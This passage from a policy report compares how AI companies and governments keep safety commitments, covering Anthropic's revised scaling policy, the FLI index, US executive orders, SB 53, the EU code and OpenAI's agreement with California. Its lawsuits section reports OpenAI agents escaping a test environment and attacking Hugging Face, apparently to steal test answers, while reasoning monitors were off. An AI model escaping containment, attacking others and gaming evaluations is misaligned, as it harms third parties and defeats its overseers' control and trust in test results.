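If the careful developer stops and its rivals carry on as before, the total risk falls to 7.8%. But if its customers, staff and influence pass to the rivals and raise each rival's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total risk rises to 9.6%. The pause does more harm than good if it raises each rival's risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

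The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that to justify not pausing, Anthropic would have to show that a pause would make its rivals more dangerous, by enough to outweigh the risk it removed, and not just that they would continue. That might happen if a less careful company took the lead. It is less likely if the rivals were already racing as fast as they could. A pause might even make rivals safer. Williams and Freund point out that it would be a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and that it might push governments to act.

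The argument doesn't apply when a company is far ahead, because it has no close rival that could take over. Anthropic accepts this, and in an appendix to the new policy it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for the model's safety, if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It also promises that, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Both conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still has the appendix.

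The old policy also had an exception for careless rivals, so its requirements were always conditional in principle. The biggest change is in what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic would keep its strict requirements unless it found that a competitor was ignoring similar ones, whereas now it can go ahead unless it finds that it has a clear lead or that its competitors are all being careful. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so they will often be unsure.

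Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons when it announced the new version. It had hoped that its thresholds would settle arguments about how dangerous models were, but the test results turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. And some of the protections it might need later, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to make them easy to meet, but this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

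Williams and Freund also report the argument that a threshold which triggers an expensive pause gives a company a reason to deny having reached it. Removing the pause is one way to fix this problem with the old policy. Another is to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to get an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, the power to request such reviews.

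Much of the criticism was about trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, though he accepted that readers could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter replied that Anthropic had clearly presented the policy as unconditional, and that in conversations over several years its employees had never described it as depending on what other companies did. Both accounts can be true, because the policy stated the commitment in its opening sentence and the exception in a footnote.

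Some critics still preferred an open retreat to a silent one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that officially breaking them now showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought an honest account of the risks was better than a promise nobody would keep. Their main worry was that other companies would copy the retreat without also publishing risk reports.

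This defence is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. But the old promise could have been useful even if Anthropic was likely to break it, because the breach would have been public and journalists, employees and legislators could have reacted to it. Releasing a model after a report of high risks would not break a promise, and would probably attract less attention.

The new policy also contains goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", on which it publicly grades itself. It reported meeting two of them within six weeks, by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is only an early step but, to Anthropic's credit, it replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

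If no company can safely stop alone, a coordinated pause is the obvious remedy. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced work, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning commits it to campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

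### The Future of Life Institute's index

The most prominent comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company in each area, and the Institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
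|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Reviewers accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves.

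The reviewers graded how good each company's practices were, not how many promises it had kept. They applied their own standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. Only one of the 37 indicators is about the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed them, so a low grade for lacking a framework does not mean they broke a promise. Anthropic withdrew its best-known commitment in February and still got the highest grade for its framework, which may well be the best of the nine despite the withdrawal.

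Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and that several of its reviewers are known for strong views on them. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer the Institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

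These are good reasons to treat the letter grades as informed opinion. They matter less for the finding on pause pledges, because much of it can be checked against the companies' own documents. The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, whose old and new policies differ on this point. OpenAI's clause on competitors also supports the finding, though the company had added it more than a year before the index appeared. The finding on Google DeepMind rests more on an accumulation of looser wording.

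When METR checked in December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were also among the six companies whose frameworks had all three main elements promised in Seoul. The index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

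## Governments' own commitments on AI

Governments have made promises about AI too, some of them binding on their own departments. The best evidence of what happened to these promises comes from the United States, where Stanford University researchers have been checking federal agencies' progress since 2022.

### Three laws and 45 requirements

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined two executive orders from Donald Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law, but a later president can cancel it.

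The first order, from February 2019, promoted AI research and required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. The second, from December 2020, required most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they used AI. The Act required the White House budget office to issue guidance on buying and using AI, and the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists.

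Lawrence and colleagues divided the three texts into 45 requirements and spent October and November 2022 looking for public evidence that agencies had met them. To find the plans and inventories, they tried the web address where each agency was supposed to post its document, then the agency's site, the government's AI website and a general web search. They gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous.

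| | Done | Not done | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| 2020 order | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 16% | 58% |

(The paper's own table has the headings for "done" and "not done" the wrong way round, as its text makes clear.)

The last column matters most because many of the requirements had no deadline or did not oblige anyone to publish the result, so an agency could have met them without leaving a public record. The true completion rate could have been anywhere from 27% to 84%. The evidence is firmer for requirements with deadlines. The AI in Government Act had four, and the responsible agencies missed them all.

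Of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI, only five had done so 18 months after the deadline. One of them, the Department of Energy, wrote "None" in every section. The health department listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it planned to take.

The inventories had similar problems. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI, 23 had not published an inventory. Customs and Border Protection used facial recognition on travellers and had a public website about it, but the system was missing from its parent department's inventory.

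### Too few specialists, and agencies nobody had told

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blamed a lack of staff, expertise and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They cited an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs took government jobs in 2020. They inferred the shortage from the results rather than measuring it at each agency. They also allowed for other explanations, such as agencies taking an order less seriously when the president who signed it is about to leave office. Trump signed the second order a month after losing the 2020 election.

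Within months of the researchers releasing their findings in December 2022, eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. They are unlikely to have hired many AI specialists in that time, which suggests that a lack of attention was part of the problem.

Unclear ownership was a separate cause. The 2019 order applied to "implementing agencies", which a White House committee was supposed to identify. The researchers asked a committee member for the list and got no answer. Some of the agencies did not know which ones were on it either. According to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*, the GAO recommended in December 2023 that the White House science office tell agencies whether they were on the list. The office disagreed, accepting that it had to help choose the agencies but saying it was not required to inform them.

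A single email might have solved this problem, but more money would not have. The GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies that December. The agencies had implemented four by July 2025, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The 150 tasks in Biden's order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed a much longer executive order on AI. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies responsible for them. About 72% of the requirements had deadlines, nearly all within a year. The largest group, 21 requirements, concerned hiring and keeping AI specialists, so the order addressed the shortage blamed in the earlier study.

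Researchers at Stanford HAI put all 150 requirements in a public tracker. For each one, they recorded separately what the White House said about progress, what the responsible agency said and what an outsider could verify. The separate records are useful when these accounts differ, as they did for the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The White House listed it as implemented in January 2024. The researchers marked it as in progress, partly because the department had not disclosed which companies had to report and partly because the duty was ongoing.

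Ninety days after the executive order on AI, the White House said that agencies had completed 21 requirements that were due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 of these (52%), rated eight as in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. It also gave a "success rate" of 90% by counting the eight unfinished requirements along with the 11 finished ones, much as Australian ministers combined Deloitte's top two ratings. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 of the 69 completions claimed after 180 days (71%).

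The 52% and 71% figures are the shares of the government's own claims that outsiders could confirm, not completion rates for the whole order. Some claims were hard to confirm for good reason. The Department of Homeland Security withheld its assessments of how AI might endanger power grids and other critical systems, since publishing them could have helped an attacker. Secrecy is an unconvincing reason in the Transportation Department's case. According to a White House fact sheet, the department had set up a working group on AI, but the researchers could find no other evidence of it.

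The GAO, which can see internal records, checked 13 of the order's management and hiring tasks and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. Agencies had probably done some of the work that Stanford could not confirm, but 13 tasks on two subjects are weak evidence about the other 137.

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) looked at what agencies had published by October 2024. Of the 35 largest agencies, 30 (86%) had posted either a plan for complying with the budget office's new AI rules or a statement that they did not use AI. The comparable figure for the 2019 order was 12%. The two groups of agencies differ, but the improvement is too large for this difference to explain much of it. This time the instructions named the agencies and set a deadline, and the White House followed up in public.

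Pressure from the White House got agencies to write plans, but many of the plans were thin, despite the 86% figure. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 25 said they were developing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how the safeguards would work. Every agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer, but 89% of the officers whose names were public already had another senior job, such as running the agency's computer systems. About 65% of agencies asked Congress for no money specifically for AI. Most of the others requested little, on average $270,000 to support the new officer, though the Defense Department requested $435 million for its digital and AI office.

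### What survived the repeal

In November 2023, the Stanford researchers suggested that the order's deadlines were tight because a new president might revoke it. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal fulfilled a promise in the Republican platform.

Axios (2025) noted that agencies had already carried out much of the order by then. What happened to each task depended largely on whether it was finished and whether it had another legal basis.

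| Kind of task | Example | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Reports and technical guidance | Likely to remain unless an agency replaced them |
| Duties that Congress had also imposed | Yearly inventories of AI use | Still required in July 2025 |
| Duties the new administration wanted | Chief AI officers | Still required in July 2025, under new budget office rules |
| Continuing duties that depended on the order | Developers' reports of safety test results | Halted on January 20, 2025 |
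| Unfinished rules | Regulations that agencies had proposed | Halted on January 20, 2025 |

The forecast for finished products came from a software industry lobbyist quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. IAPP also reported which work had stopped.

The most important loss for safety was the companies' duty to report test results. Biden had based it on the Defense Production Act, an existing law that gives the president broad powers over industry. That law allowed the government to demand the reports but did not require it to, so the duty lasted only as long as a president wanted it. The inventories, which Trump had introduced in 2020, were better protected because Congress had written them into law in 2022.

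The survival of the chief AI officers is less reassuring. The new administration kept them because it had a use for them, and its April 2025 rules put more weight on speeding up agencies' use of AI. A tracker entry reading "chief AI officer appointed" would have stayed the same throughout, even if the officer's priorities had changed.

The change of government and a deliberate reversal of policy separately affected the AI rules that week. New presidents usually pause their predecessor's unfinished rules, and Trump's regulatory freeze did this on every subject, so it would have delayed the AI rules even if he had liked them. The repeal of Biden's order specifically targeted AI policy. Three days later, Trump ordered senior officials to review everything agencies had done under that order. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, according to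 the law firm King & Spalding.

The cancelled tasks should not count as failures of implementation. Voters had chosen a president who openly opposed the order, and a government that could never drop its predecessor's policies would be hard to hold to account. But a company or foreign government relying on such an order should plan for it to last only as long as the administration that issued it. The Stanford researchers last updated their tracker in June 2024 and closed it after the repeal, so it has no final status for most of the 150 requirements.

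### Britain's action plan and its missing bill

In its manifesto for the 2024 British election, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The party won, but its commitment was more cautious in that July's King's Speech, which set out the new government's programme. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI. By the end of 2025 the government had not published even a draft AI bill.

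The most likely cause of this is that ministers had come to care more about attracting AI investment. A change of government cannot explain it, because the same party wrote both texts. A shortage of staff is also an unlikely reason, since ministers found time for dozens of other bills. Unlike Trump, they never announced a reversal, and the softer wording let them say they were still seeking the right law.

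The government was much more definite about growth. In January 2025 it agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Some are easy to check, such as expanding the computing capacity available to public researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. The main safety recommendation is to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. This recommendation has no defined endpoint, so ministers could call it complete after one budget increase or leave it open indefinitely.

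The government published a progress report after a year. The science department coordinates the plan and is responsible for many of its actions, so the report is a self-report, like the updates on the Grenfell recommendations. A count of completed actions would be a poor measure of safety anyway, because the plan did not include the promised law.

### A pledge that faded between summits

Governments have also made promises to each other about AI at a series of international summits. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to identify the AI safety risks that concerned them all. In Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would identify thresholds at which an advanced model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. A day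 earlier, AI companies had promised to set thresholds of their own.

The statement issued at the Paris summit in February 2025 called for inclusive and sustainable AI but set no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. Britain said it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused mainly on spreading AI's benefits more widely, and its closing declaration set no thresholds either.

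France had chosen a broader programme for its summit before the American election, so Trump's return to office does not explain why the subject had slipped down the agenda, though it probably made agreement harder. The more basic problem was that no one was responsible for the thresholds. The summits had no permanent secretariat, each host chose its own priorities, and the ministers in Seoul did not name anyone to draft the proposals. Bletchley led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, but the report reviews research and does not check whether governments keep their commitments. The summits also had no equivalent of the outside reviewers who assess promises made through the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments that pledge to be more transparent.

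The companies' pledge at Seoul applied to each signatory separately, so METR could list which ones had published a framework. But because the ministers had promised to produce something together, no single government missed a deadline when it did not appear.

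## AI commitments backed by law

Nobody outside an AI company can enforce a purely voluntary promise, but some AI promises now have legal force. OpenAI made several such promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not oppose its restructuring. Three American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply with its AI law.

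### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In 2025 it wanted to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have challenged the plan because he supervises charities that hold assets in the state. On October 27, 2025, he and OpenAI signed an agreement, published as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, issued a parallel statement the next day, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

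Under the memorandum, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes, such as a new mission or a change of control.

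Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and neither can end it alone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. An outsider who suspects a breach can complain to the attorney general but has no right to sue under the memorandum.

A judge would find some of the terms much easier to apply than others. OpenAI promised to change who sat on its boards within a year, which a judge could readily check. It also promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any safety work would satisfy.

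### The second independent director

When OpenAI restructured, every director of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. People who sit on both boards are poorly placed to oversee the company on the nonprofit's behalf. The memorandum therefore required that within a year "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

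Ten months later this had not happened, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but both sat on the nonprofit's board and the company's. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who had led its AI alignment work from 2017 to 2021, to the nonprofit's board and safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

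Critics of the company published an *OpenAI Report Card* that autumn. It concedes that the appointment met the requirement, but calls it the "bare minimum" and says it came at the last minute. It also says the memorandum required the Foundation to "add" a director, which the text doesn't say. On a strict reading, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, so Christiano would not count and one of the people on both boards should have left the company's board. On a looser reading, it means anyone serving when the year ends, which includes Christiano.

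The Foundation's board is about equally independent under either reading. With Christiano added, nine of its 11 directors (82%) also sit on the company's board. If one of those nine had left the company's board instead, the figure would have been eight of ten (80%). The critics are right that most directors still have divided loyalties, but Bonta accepted that when he asked for only one more independent director.

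The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The report card also misstates this as a requirement that the Foundation staff its safety committee properly. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Having no such staff is a serious weakness for a committee of part-time directors, though it may not breach the memorandum.

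The committee has used its powers at least occasionally. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee, so although outsiders can confirm that OpenAI appointed Christiano, they can't judge how well he and his colleagues oversee the company.

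### State laws on safety frameworks

The memorandum binds one company, but California's SB 53 covers every large developer of the most advanced models. The law took effect in January 2026, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and may not make false or misleading statements about whether they have done so.

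Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul, and SB 53 makes it a legal duty. A company can still replace a strict rule with a loose one, as long as it explains why.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows less time for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. Neither California nor New York requires these audits, so officials there will depend more on what companies tell them, on whistleblowers and on their own investigations.

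OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, Fortune (2026) reported. Its proposals included independent audits and controls for shutting models down. OpenAI made the request a month after its models had hacked another company. An expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

### The European code of practice

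Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. A code of practice published a month earlier describes one way to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

More than two dozen companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance by other means.

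Signing the code makes it easier for a company to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

That year ended in August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models. It can now demand documents and test models itself. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. The code is still voluntary, so any fine would be for breaching the Act rather than the code.

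| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforceable from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
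| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. A single $1 million penalty would hardly matter to such a company, though a court case would also bring publicity and force it to hand over documents.

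The code also sets more detailed requirements for the content of frameworks than SB 53 does. Signatories must define levels of risk, decide in advance which levels they will accept, and normally bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They send their frameworks to the AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if doing so helps reduce the risks. A company such as Mistral, which signed the code but had published no framework under the Seoul commitments, could therefore satisfy the AI Office without publishing anything.

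### The Midas Project's complaint

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but was treating it as if it had. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, argued that this classification triggered further safeguards. OpenAI's framework required protections against a High-risk model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

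OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tested for that ability and not found it, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

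OpenAI may have always intended this interpretation, but it wrote the rule itself and explained the interpretation in the safety report released with the model. If it had clarified the framework beforehand, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Only the attorney general can ask a court for penalties under SB 53, and Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute also shows how liability could discourage caution. OpenAI rated the model High without being sure that the rating was warranted, and the rating led to the accusation. A company that expects to be sued over the duties attached to a high rating has a reason to wait for definitive evidence before giving one.

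### The lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the attack and reported it to the FBI.

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI on August 3, telling it to preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. In the letter (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026), they said that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

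The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own policies. OpenAI's own account offers some support for this. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to those evaluations on June 27, more than three weeks before it disclosed the attack, but advised that stopping them "was not required". A court has yet to decide whether any of this was unlawful.

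The complaint's first page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, for example, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only in some circumstances. The Unfair Competition Law is much broader and prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

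Its penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and if a million users were misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

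The investigation has already revealed information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the complaint, the company had told the public about only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. But the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Investigators have a legal right to a response, but they may need a judge to compel a complete one.

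On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law, seeking a court order rather than money. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from systems they cannot control. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

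### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to promise less. The best before-and-after evidence comes from OpenAI. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before SB 53 became law. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain compared the two frameworks.

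| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models that reach a critical level of danger** | OpenAI will stop developing them further | No such promise |
| **Outside experts** | They will help to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| **Internal safety advisers** | They are responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are good enough | No such responsibility |
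| **Models used only inside OpenAI** | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The comparison comes from a critic of the company, but the differences are specific enough to check against the two documents. They fit the worry closely, since the narrower promises are in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. The new framework also appeared three months after the Midas Project used the old one to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

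OpenAI kept the older framework, however, so it now has a broad policy that it describes as its own and a narrower one for legal purposes. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Separating the two lets a company keep an ambitious goal without risking a fine each time it falls short. But readers may assume that the stronger policy is legally enforceable when probably only the weaker one is.

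In its older framework, OpenAI said it would set out safeguards for critically dangerous models before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had classed its forthcoming model Astra as critical in cybersecurity by September 2026 without setting out those safeguards. OpenAI did slow some of Astra's training and promised to update the framework.

Legal liability can't fully explain the weaker promises, because companies were loosening their frameworks before these laws applied. OpenAI added its exception for reckless competitors five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it mainly cited other reasons. The evidence does show that some companies make narrower promises to regulators than to the public. But with so few companies, and several pressures on them at once, it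 is unclear how much stronger their voluntary promises would have been without the laws.

Leaving a promise out of the legal document may not protect a company. California's suit relies on OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards, wherever they appeared. If the state wins, companies will have a reason to be careful about every safety claim, which could lead them to make more honest claims or just fewer.

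Legislators can limit this problem by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, including catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, but lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project summarized the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The European code gives developers less discretion, because a signatory that didn't promise outside evaluation of a high-risk model would usually have to justify the omission to the AI Office.

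## Which conditions make implementation more likely

Seven conditions recur across the nine cases. In the table, "yes" means a condition held for most of the recommendations or promises, and "part" means it held for some of them or only for a time. Most rows describe one episode from a larger case. Two cases have two rows because conditions differed so much within them.

| Case | Specific wording | Owner with money and authority | Deadline | Duty to reply in public | Permanent outside tracker | Penalty or legal duty | Sustained pressure | Result |
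|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence reform, 1991–2001 | Part | Part | No | No | No | No | No | 10% fully implemented |
| Coroner's letter after Lakanal House | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | No | Yes | No new guidance after four years |
| Australian deaths in custody | Part | Part | No | Part | No | No | Yes | 64% complete, on a disputed count |
| NTSB and GAO | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 82% and 78% implemented |
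| Responsible Care in the 1990s | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Part | No extra cut in pollution |
| Nuclear utilities and INPO | Part | Yes | Part | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Fewer emergency shutdowns, cause unclear |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Yes | No | Part | No | No | Part | Public evidence for 53% of indicators |
| Seoul commitments | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | No | Yes | 12 of 20 published a framework, and several weakened it |
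| US orders and law on AI, 2019–2020 | Part | No | Part | Part | No | Yes | No | 27% done, 58% unknown |
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | 86% of large agencies filed a plan or statement, but Trump revoked the order |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Director added on time, vaguer promises hard to test |

The marks are judgements, and several are debatable, but no single column matches the results. The NTSB and GAO have the highest rates although they cannot compel anyone to act, while federal agencies missed all four of the legal deadlines in the AI in Government Act. The rows also involve very different tasks, since rewriting a maintenance manual is much easier than reorganising the CIA. Changes within a single case and studies from other fields are more informative.

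That evidence best supports specific wording, followed by a legal duty with consequences, an owner with authority and a permanent tracker. It gives weaker support to deadlines and outside pressure, and the least to a duty to reply. The middle of this ranking is less certain than the two ends.

### Specific wording

Shekelle and colleagues tested the effect of wording in a trial. They gave doctors written descriptions of patients, along with either specific or vague guidelines on ordering tests. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the doctors with specific guidelines ordered more of the appropriate tests and fewer of the inappropriate ones. The patients were invented, though, and a doctor can order a test without persuading anyone else.

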